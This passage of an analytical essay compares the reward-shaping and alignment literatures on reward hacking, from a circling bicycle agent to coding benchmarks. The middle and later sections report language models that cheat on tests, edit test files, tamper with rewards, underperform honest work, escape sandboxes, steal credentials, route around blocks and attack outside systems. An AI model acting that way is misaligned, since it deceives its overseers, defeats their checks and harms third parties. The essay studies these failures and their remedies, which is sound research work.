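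The most important omission is the reward for reaching the goal. Without it, a reader can't tell that the base reward favored reaching the goal over circling, and the bicycle looks like the boat in CoastRunners, where the only reward was the faulty one. Christian includes this detail, so a listener can see that the fault was in the hint. The list's entry groups staying upright and making progress as things the designers rewarded, which makes it harder to distinguish the task from the hint.

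Some researchers who study reward shaping have also adopted the alignment researchers' vocabulary. Forbes and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* and describe the bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat as agents that "hack" a shaping reward. They present their method for converting other added rewards to the potential form partly as a safety measure. They guarantee only that an agent can't hack the converted reward once it has converged to an optimal policy, which leaves open what it might do earlier in training.

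### Checking the anecdotes

Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, tried to document such stories more reliably in *AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026. They collected 26 anecdotes representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts by the scientists involved. The rest come from interviews, papers and other public descriptions, and the team sometimes contacted the scientists to clarify details. The paper names the source of each anecdote and marks direct quotations, so readers can tell a scientist's own words from the retelling.

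Alignment researchers who collected examples of such failures mostly left out staged tests, in which researchers build a situation to find out whether a model will deceive or threaten someone, because they wanted behaviour that surprised people who were working on something else. The circling bicycle qualifies because Randløv and Alstrøm were trying to get it to a goal, not to demonstrate that rewards can fail.

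The collection presents reward hacking alongside successes, beginning with examples such as a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised Go players so much that they thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same process produces both discoveries and exploits, because an agent that learns from reward will keep a strategy that scores well even if no human has ever used it. This makes a general fix harder to imagine, because preventing the agent from doing anything unexpected would also prevent the discoveries. Potential-based shaping avoids this loss, but only because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, including those that exploit the reward.

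Dharna and colleagues extend the lesson to foundation models, the large models that developers train on internet data and then often refine with reinforcement learning. They argue that the old failures persist in these models, even though training on so much human writing might have been expected to teach them what people mean by a task. They also argue that the models' new abilities can "supercharge" the failures.

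Their cases are good evidence for the first half of that claim, because a few well-documented examples are enough to show that a failure still occurs. The second half compares weaker and stronger models, so testing it would require failure rates for both on the same tasks. Anecdotes chosen because they surprised people can't provide those rates, however carefully someone has checked them.

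## The argument that optimizers exploit any misspecification

The alignment reading makes a claim about rewards in general. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. The reward a designer writes differs somewhere from what the designer wants.
2. Learning moves an agent towards behaviour that earns the written reward.
3. Stronger learners find differences that weaker ones miss.
4. Repairing the known faults does not remove all the others.

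If all four claims are true, a designer who trains increasingly capable agents should expect one agent to exploit a fault eventually, however many faults the designer has already fixed. The popular version, that optimizers exploit any misspecification, is a stronger claim, because an agent could exploit one fault in a reward without exploiting the others.

The circling bicycle supports only part of this argument. It shows a learner following a faulty reward, but one case can't support a claim about "any" misspecification. Randløv and Alstrøm didn't compare weaker and stronger learners, and they reported only one faulty reward before they solved the task.

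### When a proxy is safe to optimize

A difference between the written reward and the intended one matters only if it can change which behaviour comes out ahead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a definition. Let $J_P$ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and $J_T$ its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

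$$J_P(\pi) < J_P(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the score but worsens the result. If no switch between policies does both, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy can still give equal scores to policies that the designer would rank differently.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. The robot can clean or leave each room, which gives it eight policies. This proxy is unhackable because any two policies with different proxy scores differ by at least 1, and the kitchen is worth only 1, so the policy with the higher proxy score is never truly worse. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic, which is truly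 worth 1, above cleaning only the other two rooms, which is worth 2.

The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. It averages 1.9 on the proxy and 2.9 on the true reward. Another always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen, and scores 2 on both. The proxy ranks the second robot higher, although that robot does less of what the owner wants.

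Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose each action with some probability, any two rewards are hackable unless one gives every policy the same return or the two rank all policies in the same order.

The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum, with each reward weighted by how often the policy collects it. Policies can be pictured as points on a map, where each reward function has straight, parallel contour lines. If the lines for two reward functions run at different angles, a short step from any point with space on all sides can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't prevent this, because that region also contains such points.

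A finite set of policies has gaps between its points, so a reward's contour lines can turn slightly without reversing the ranking of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if at least two of the policies behave differently, every reward has another that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They find this second reward by gradually turning the original towards one that would reverse the ranking of some pair, and stopping when a pair first ties.

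A reward and its potential-shaped version rank all policies alike, so they are one of the rare unhackable pairs. (The paper's abstract leaves out this exception and mentions only constant rewards, but the theorem includes it.)

The theorem shows that a bad switch exists, but it doesn't show that training will make it. The robot that sometimes skips the bedroom can gain the missing 0.1 by cleaning the bedroom every time while still cleaning the kitchen, which raises its true reward to 3. The proxy gives the robot no reason to stop cleaning the kitchen unless that work uses battery it needs elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and note that their definition also counts harmless reversals. For example, a dishwashing robot would score badly if it solved climate change instead of washing dishes, but it is very unlikely to find a way to do that.

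Even an objective as simple as winning at chess can leave a gap between what the designer rewards and what they want, depending on what the agent can do. People who ask for a win usually mean one within the rules. A program that can only output legal moves has no way to cheat, but an agent with access to the computer running the game may have several. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which reasoning models that were supposed to play chess showed behaviour resembling specification gaming.

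Researchers can look directly for gaps in a reward model learned from examples. *HARVE* (2026) describes 1,203 matched pairs of answers, one good and one that games the scoring, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. Across eight reward models, it reports severe failures on particular patterns. The benchmark is designed to expose weaknesses, so these results are evidence that exploits exist, but not that a model in training would find them.

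### Counting the rewards that worked

The catalogues of specification gaming collect only failures, so they cannot show how often rewards fail. The 62 cases on Krakovna's list would mean a failure rate of 62 per cent if they came from 100 rewards, but about 0.006 per cent if they came from a million.

Collecting more cases would not solve this. A better design is to choose the rewards first and then report every result, including the unremarkable ones. In an early example from 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote faulty proxy rewards by hand and trained agents on them. According to Skalse and colleagues, this led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

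These rewards were wrong on purpose, so that figure isn't the failure rate of ordinary rewards. In the other four settings, even deliberate faults didn't lead to hacking. If "any misspecification" means every faulty reward with every learner, those four settings show that the claim is false. A defender of the alignment reading has to claim instead that stronger learners, or longer training, would find the remaining faults.

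### Exploits that training never reaches

Yang and colleagues write that the reward function "directly determines what behaviors the policy will learn". This is nearly true of how the reward affects each update. In a basic policy-gradient method, the agent samples a behaviour, and training makes that behaviour more or less likely depending on the return that followed. But training can only reinforce an exploit that the agent has tried.

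Suppose an agent's initial policy would stumble on an exploit once in a million episodes. If it trains for 100,000 episodes and nothing else makes the exploit more likely, the chance that it ever tries it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

If the rate were one in 10,000, the agent would find the exploit about ten times on average, and each success would make the next one more likely. The same fault in the reward can therefore ruin some training runs without harming others.

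*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that trained language models on scores from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The scoring had biases that a model could exploit, but in two settings no hacking appeared. The paper's hypothesis is that the exploitable behaviour was rare in those settings, and that the models might have needed many more training steps to discover it. Where hacking did appear, the time before it began varied widely.

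This limits what a designer can learn from a training run with no visible problems, because the fault may still be there. But if training stops before the agent finds the exploit, the designer has a working agent. This presumably happens often and goes unpublished.

Large language models explore in settings with many possible exploits, so they find even rare ones. *Section 4a* is part of a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its tests of the model. It reports that the model tried to get around its training environment's network restrictions in about 5 in every 10,000 episodes and succeeded in about 1.

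### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Another objection to the premise about learning is that reward can shape an agent without becoming its goal. The 1998 rider chose actions by comparing estimates of future reward, so reward was its goal in a fairly literal sense. A language model that learns by policy gradients need not contain such estimates. If training repeatedly rewards it for passing tests by editing the test files, it might learn to satisfy whoever is grading, to make tests pass, or just to edit test files. All three would earn the same reward in training but could lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

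The premise holds despite this objection because it requires only that rewarded behaviour becomes more common. A model that learned to cheat in training will not necessarily seek reward wherever it can.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated what such a model does seek. They trained a large model on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be hackable, which they considered a plausible stand-in for training in which nobody had worked hard to prevent reward hacking. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never made unauthorised attacks in those tests.

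The model's written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score, and the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. So reward can become something like a goal, though in this case it was a limited one. When there was no clear grader and no misaligned action that would earn a high score, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues also found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode.

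*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) covers a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 and examined cases where people's instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded. The model increasingly favoured the grader as training went on. The survey is from MIRI, an institute that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI, so its selection of evidence leans towards failures.

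### Sudden drops in true reward

Pan and colleagues (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. They used four environments: traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied an agent's capability by changing how large its neural network was, how finely it could adjust its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

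In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The proxy was the average speed of all the cars, and the true objective was a short average journey time. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car before it joined, so the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the stopped car waiting.

The researchers called abrupt changes like this phase transitions. The four-state loop, with its bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, has a similar threshold at a discount factor of about 0.9952. At that point, going to the goal and circling for ever are both worth about 105 with the bonus. On the base reward alone, the direct trip is worth about 96 and endless circling about −208. As the discount factor rises past the threshold, the best return with the bonus changes smoothly, but the base return of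 the policy that achieves it drops by about 300.

The navigation agents that circled at the edge of their goal fit this pattern, because the fault did much more damage with the largest network than with a smaller one. But neither case shows that capability always makes hacking worse, and studies of language models have found results in both directions.

### Why studies of language models disagree

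*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. Models were told to follow the written task, so they could pass only by cheating, and the pass rate was therefore the cheating rate. When a single test was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of realistic software repair tasks from one benchmark, but on only 2.9 per cent of similarly altered short programming problems.

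The more capable models generally cheated more on the software repairs, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite overall trend. The study gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests checked selecting, joining and grouping data separately, and a hidden test might require all three at once. The study measured reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests.

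All the models did almost perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones. The gap was larger for weaker models, though even the strongest had one, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

The two measures are biased in opposite directions. Impossible tasks make weak models look more honest than they are, because a model that tries to cheat but fails counts as honest. The hidden-test gap probably makes weak models look less honest than they are. Zhao and colleagues treat a gap as gaming because a program that meets the specification would pass both sets of tests. But a programmer who builds each feature honestly but makes mistakes connecting them also leaves a gap, and weak models probably make more such mistakes.

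Thaman avoids both problems by recording success and cheating separately. The benchmark gives models multi-step tasks that they can solve honestly, and logs whether they read hidden answers, alter the scoring or skip required work. In one task, a model has to find identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. In one run, o3 instead found a file of precomputed answers that the task description didn't mention, and copied the answers in two calls.

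The table gives percentages for seven of the 13 models in the study.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

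Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, yet one never exploited the standard tasks and the other did so in more than a tenth of its attempts. General ability can't account for that difference. The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. The gap between their exploit rates is evidence that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, though Thaman acknowledges that it isn't a clean test because the rest of their later training also differed.

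Harder tasks raised the exploit rate for every model, although the available exploits stayed the same. The typical honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise reports that hacking increases with difficulty for most of the models and environments it covers, and that models that kept a memory across several games tended to hack again once they had started.

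Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found a similar effect in scientific reasoning. They looked for answers that models had reached by guessing or searching for a number that fit, when the problem called for a derivation. These made up 2.2 per cent of solutions to common problems and 37.4 per cent on a much harder benchmark. Weaker models were more likely to do this when they couldn't solve a problem properly. Because the study covers answers to test questions, it is evidence about when models take shortcuts, but it doesn't show how they learned to do so during training.

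These findings suggest that a task's difficulty relative to the model's ability matters more than either alone. A stronger model may cheat less on a given task because solving it honestly has become easy. This advantage disappears if developers then set harder tasks, as they generally do.

Results for newer models are also mixed. *Reward Hacking*, another page of the third-party notes on Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 per cent of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0 per cent for the weaker Claude Opus 4.6. When instructed not to hack, they hacked 20.0 and 37.5 per cent respectively. But Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on a suite of software tasks than any other public model the evaluation group METR had tested in the same way.

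The premise is easier to defend as a claim about which exploits a model can find. According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and decoded them. It succeeded twice and failed in 16 other attempts. Weaker models would have little chance of doing this even once. A developer could therefore see hacks become rarer but harder to anticipate.

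### What repairs have achieved

Many of the repairs work well. Thaman compared the standard environments with hardened ones that restricted access to files, protected the scoring code and verified each step. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of attempts, while the share of tasks that models solved barely changed (83.2 and 82.8 per cent). These precautions were straightforward, but public benchmarks rarely include them.

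Zhong and colleagues got large effects from changing what models could see and what they could do when stuck. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it also reduced honest performance. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance but left other ways to cheat. When models could flag a task for a person instead of continuing, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent, though the option had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

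Instructions are less dependable. On the short programming problems, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from over 85 per cent to 1 per cent, but o3 still cheated on 33 per cent. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero cites, the model still reward hacked 80 per cent of the time when told "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent of the time when asked to use only methods the designer likely intended.

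When developers block one behaviour, models sometimes look for another way to do the same thing. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried to get round the block using other commands. In a more serious case, OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training, at first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. In July 2026, after a crash revealed this, OpenAI revoked their access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards, they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

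These cases support the claim that faults remain after repairs, but they don't show how much harm the remaining faults do. A fall from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent may be enough for a developer if each exploit only spoils a test result, but it is not enough if one exploit in a thousand involves an attack on another company. Some repairs also fix many faults at once. Basing an added reward on potentials removes the gain it would otherwise give for going in loops, and hiding the tests removes every exploit that depends on reading them.

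The laboratories expect to keep working on reward hacking. Qi and colleagues write that the industry lacks a general solution to it. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage bad behaviour, and warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. During outside testing, however, it exploited a weakness in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

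Some methods try to limit the damage from faults that developers haven't found. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's parameters change direction much more during training runs that lead to hacking than during clean ones. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, restricting updates to the directions seen in a clean run delayed the exploitation of shortcuts and better preserved performance. The delay helps if training ends before the exploit takes hold, but the method needs a clean run for comparison.

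Another approach is to change what the model learns from cheating. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that when a model learned to reward hack, it also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. They responded with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. If the instructions forbid cheating but the reward encourages it, a model that cheats to earn the reward also practises disobeying instructions. Telling the model that it may reward hack removes that conflict, although Rogero notes that researchers still don't understand well why the method works.

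Strict prohibitions during training had the opposite effect, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. An instruction that makes a finished model cheat less can therefore do harm if it is used in training with a faulty reward. Inoculation doesn't repair the reward either, so the model keeps exploiting it. The method is also incomplete, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide the wider misbehaviour without removing it, until something in the context triggers it.

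## How far the two literatures disagree

The two readings overlap. Early reinforcement learning papers already warned about exploitation, so alignment researchers were not the first to see the danger. Alignment researchers also use the shaping diagnosis. Stuart Russell, who helped prove the 1999 theorem, now opposes writing rewards by hand.

### Early warnings about exploitation

Randløv and Alstrøm described the circling in their own paper, as a reason to design such rewards with great care. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about chess. A program should earn reward only for winning, they write, because if it also earns reward for taking pieces, it might find a way to take them "even at the cost of losing the game". The warning was already in the first edition of their textbook, which came out in the same year as the bicycle paper. (The second edition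 has a cover design based on the paths of Randløv's simulated bicycle.)

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and each captured piece 0.2. A program that takes twelve pieces and loses earns 1.4, while a program that wins after a single capture earns 1.2. Taking pieces usually helps a program win, but the reward for captures can outweigh the result of the game.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to put this kind of knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates instead of the reward. The 1999 theorem allows some hints in the reward, but the two recommendations are nearly the same. Wiewiora, who called shaping "powerful but precarious", proved that raising a learner's initial value estimates by a potential has the same effect as adding the matching shaping reward.

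The textbook covers faulty base rewards too. In one exercise, a robot earns 1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, without discounting, and it doesn't get better at escaping. Sutton and Barto ask whether the designer has effectively communicated the aim. As with a bicycle rewarded only for arriving, a slow escape earns as much as a quick one, and adding a potential-based shaping reward would not change that. A penalty of 1 per step, which the textbook describes as a common reward for mazes, would give the quicker escape a higher return.

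The necessity half of the theorem is also a warning. Ng, Harada and Russell's result covers hints that nobody has tried yet, so it is more general than any list of anecdotes. But it applies only to changes to a base reward that the designer already accepts. None of these warnings addresses how the same fault might do more damage as learning algorithms improve, which became a central concern in alignment.

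### The shaping diagnosis in alignment research

In DeepMind's 2020 post, Krakovna and colleagues describe shaping rewards that are not potential-based as one of several causes of specification gaming. The others include badly specified outcomes, errors in reward models learned from people, simulator bugs, and agents that tamper with the reward. They thank two reinforcement learning researchers, Hado van Hasselt and Csaba Szepesvári, for comments on the post.

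"Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" defines task specification broadly enough to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards. By that definition, the designers of the bicycle experiment misspecified the task. A shaping researcher could reply that they specified the task correctly but chose a bad aid for learning it. The disagreement is mostly about words, since both sides would blame the bonus for progress.

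Krakovna and colleagues distinguish two perspectives on specification gaming. Researchers who develop learning algorithms want an agent that achieves whatever objective they give it. If their benchmark is an Atari game, it doesn't matter whether the agent gets its score through a loophole, and finding one is a good sign for the algorithm. For researchers who want an agent to do something useful, such as stacking bricks, exploiting a loophole is a problem. A better algorithm can make this problem worse, because it may find an intricate exploit that a weaker algorithm would miss.

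The bicycle is an awkward example of success from the first perspective, because the rider probably did badly on both the written and the intended objective. The boat in CoastRunners is a much better example.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) are more optimistic than the popular version of the alignment reading. They think reward gaming, where an agent exploits a fault in the reward function, can in principle be solved by improving the reward. Whether people can do this in practice is, they think, one of the biggest open questions about their approach and possibly its greatest weakness.

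They separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it by training an agent on a reward model learned from a user's feedback. Sutton and Barto draw almost the same distinction when they write that a reward should express what the designer wants the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it.

In principle, a reward that makes the desired behavior optimal exists whenever the agent can behave as the user wants whatever happens by chance. The designer could reward the agent only if its complete history of actions and observations is one in which it behaves that way. But anyone who could write down the set of all such histories would already have solved the specification problem. The 1999 theorem is more practical, because a designer can calculate a safe added reward from any bounded potential.

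Leike and colleagues report evidence on both sides. Researchers had successfully trained agents on learned rewards in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated movement tasks. But when a new Atari agent learned from a trained reward model that had been frozen, its predicted reward rose while its actual game score plummeted. If the user keeps giving feedback during training, they can correct loopholes as the agent finds them.

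Leike and colleagues also cite the 1999 paper, suggesting that a user with useful hints could teach the model a shaped reward. The potential condition would be hard to enforce here. A user who praises every approach to the goal and ignores every retreat could teach the model to treat the bicycle's bonus as part of the task. This worry is realistic because, as Leike and colleagues note, people who reward agents directly often end up teaching a shaped reward.

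### Stuart Russell and inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the search for behaviour that earns a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this, inferring from behaviour a reward that would explain it. Skalse and colleagues credit the idea to a 1998 paper by Russell, published a year before the shaping theorem.

Some of the evidence for Russell's later opposition to hand-written rewards is second-hand, including Brian Christian's account in the 2021 podcast interview. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, quote a stronger proposal from a 2024 *Science* article that Russell co-wrote. It would forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", partly out of concern that such agents might tamper with their reward or remove people who stand in the way of it. Agents could do this even if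 the designer had made no mistake in the form of the reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning came before the theorem and in the same year as the bicycle paper, which rules out the simplest explanation, that Russell turned to inferring rewards after seeing how badly shaping could go wrong. He may have seen shaping and inferring rewards as parts of one subject, the relationship between rewards and the behaviour they produce, and become more opposed to hand-written rewards as AI systems became more capable. That is plausible, but it is an inference from the order of the publications. Christian gives unpredictable loopholes as the reason for the change and doesn't attribute it to the bicycle.

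The two literatures are also connected mathematically. Policy invariance lets a designer add hints to a reward without changing which behaviour is optimal, but it also means that someone who infers a reward from optimal behaviour can't tell whether the reward includes potentials.

That ambiguity is harmless, because the potentials wouldn't change the best policy in a new environment either, but other ambiguities can matter. In the four-state loop, with no discounting and a penalty of 1 per step, arrival rewards of 50 and 100 both lead the rider straight to the goal. Suppose a shortcut then opens from A to the goal. It saves two steps, and so 2 in penalties, but has a 3 per cent chance of a fall that ends the ride. That risk lowers the expected arrival reward by 1.5 if the reward is 50, and by 3 if it is 100. The rider should therefore take the shortcut if the reward is 50 but not if it is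 100, and we can't tell from the earlier rides which it is.

Alignment research now uses the 1999 theorem behind the shaping reading. Skalse and colleagues extended it by working out every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies in a given task. They present their work as addressing an open problem about learning rewards that Leike and colleagues had raised. Their result lets a researcher judge whether the ambiguity that a particular kind of data leaves about the reward matters for a particular use.

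### Checking the base reward first

Other researchers treat reward design as an engineering problem that begins before any shaping. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars with reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail, and proposed eight checks for a reward function. Most of the checks don't require training an agent.

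One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would rank the parked car higher. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score. In a simple example from Knox's slides, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing, so it finishes with 3, while the parked car finishes with 0.

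If the progress reward is a hint, the car keeps credit for its progress after the crash, which is the error Grześ identified. Setting the potential to zero at every ending would cancel the 4 and leave the crash at −1, below the parked car. But it would also cancel the progress reward for a successful trip, so the designer would need a separate reward for arriving. The theorem is useful only once the designer has decided what the base reward is.

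Many of the driving papers had skipped that decision. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. None of the eight they examined in detail explicitly separated the shaping reward from the true one or discussed whether the shaping was safe. According to Booth, Knox and colleagues, designers often replace the true reward with a denser one because the true one is too sparse to learn from. The shaping reading depends on a sound base reward to return to, which the designers in these cases may never have written.

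Even a reward that ranks individual outcomes correctly can give a higher score to a policy that takes too much risk. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten still averages 4 per trip, more than staying parked. The break-even point is one crash in six trips.

Knox and colleagues calculated this point for the nine published rewards. Even the strictest allowed a policy to crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it. Potential-based shaping can't correct a reward that allows too much risk, because it preserves the base reward's ranking of policies.

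Knox and colleagues illustrate a common loophole with an agent that moves in circles to collect reward for progress. They object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they think it is unfair to blame the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed reward. In a 2021 preprint, they wrote that the existence of a loophole implies reward shaping, which would make the shaping reading true of every loophole. The journal version leaves that sentence out, and the cleaning robot with the rug is a good counterexample to it. The robot exploited a base reward that counted squares that looked clean, which involves shaping only if "shaping" means any difference between the reward and what the designer wants.

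All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the agent behaved satisfactorily. This may explain why the published driving rewards had no catastrophic loopholes, since the designers would have noticed them. But the finished reward may work only with the algorithm and amount of training used to test it. Knox and colleagues make an exception for shaping rewards, which they regard as part of solving the task rather than defining it. By that standard, Randløv and Alstrøm were entitled to change the bonus after they saw the agent ride in circles.

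Experts find base rewards hard to write even for toy problems. Knox's slides describe a study in which reinforcement learning experts wrote rewards for an agent that has to travel between food and water. Fifty-three per cent of them wrote a reward whose optimal policy did not perform the task well when the food and water were far apart. Most (83 per cent) ranked the agent's possible conditions, such as being hungry but not thirsty, and gave each a number, but they reasoned poorly about how those numbers would add up over time.

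Knox recommends first writing a base reward that matches what people want, then adding a separate shaping reward only if needed. The designer can then plot the return from the base reward alongside the return with shaping. For the circling rider, the return with shaping would have climbed while the base return stayed at 0, so the designer could have spotted the problem without watching the bicycle.

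### What each approach takes for granted

Sutton and Barto always place the calculation of the reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. The bicycle agent met this condition, since none of its nine actions could alter the reward function. Krakovna and colleagues accept the assumption for an agent in a sealed simulator but not for one acting in the world, where the reward function is stored on a computer or the preferences are in someone's head. Leike and colleagues give the example of Super Mario World, where a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score.

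A reward can also become unsafe when the agent gains new abilities. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that earns a reward of 1 for each empty can it collects. It can only search, wait or recharge its battery, so it has no way to exploit the reward. If it could also empty its bin onto the floor, the same reward function would create a positive reward cycle.

| Approach | Main question | What it takes for granted | What counts as success |
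|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Which hints can speed up learning without changing the task? | The base reward and the agent's possible actions | The same policies are optimal with and without the hint |
| Reward engineering | Does the base reward rank outcomes and risks as people would? | People's judgements about simple cases | The reward agrees with those judgements |
| Alignment | Will the agent do what people want, even as it becomes more capable? | People's intentions, which nobody may have written down | The agent's behaviour matches those intentions |

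The two literatures' research questions are compatible. An added reward can pass the shaping test while the agent fails the alignment test. The cleaning robot is an example, if its potential met the theorem's conditions.

The two literatures disagree in practice about what to do when nobody can be confident in the base reward. Leike and colleagues propose learning it from people. Knox proposes finding out where reward design can cause dangerous misalignment, fixing it if possible, and otherwise identifying where people shouldn't use reward design. The *Science* article proposes prohibiting the most capable long-term planning agents, but accepts that governments might one day permit them after rigorous technical and regulatory work. Knox presents better reward design as part of that work.
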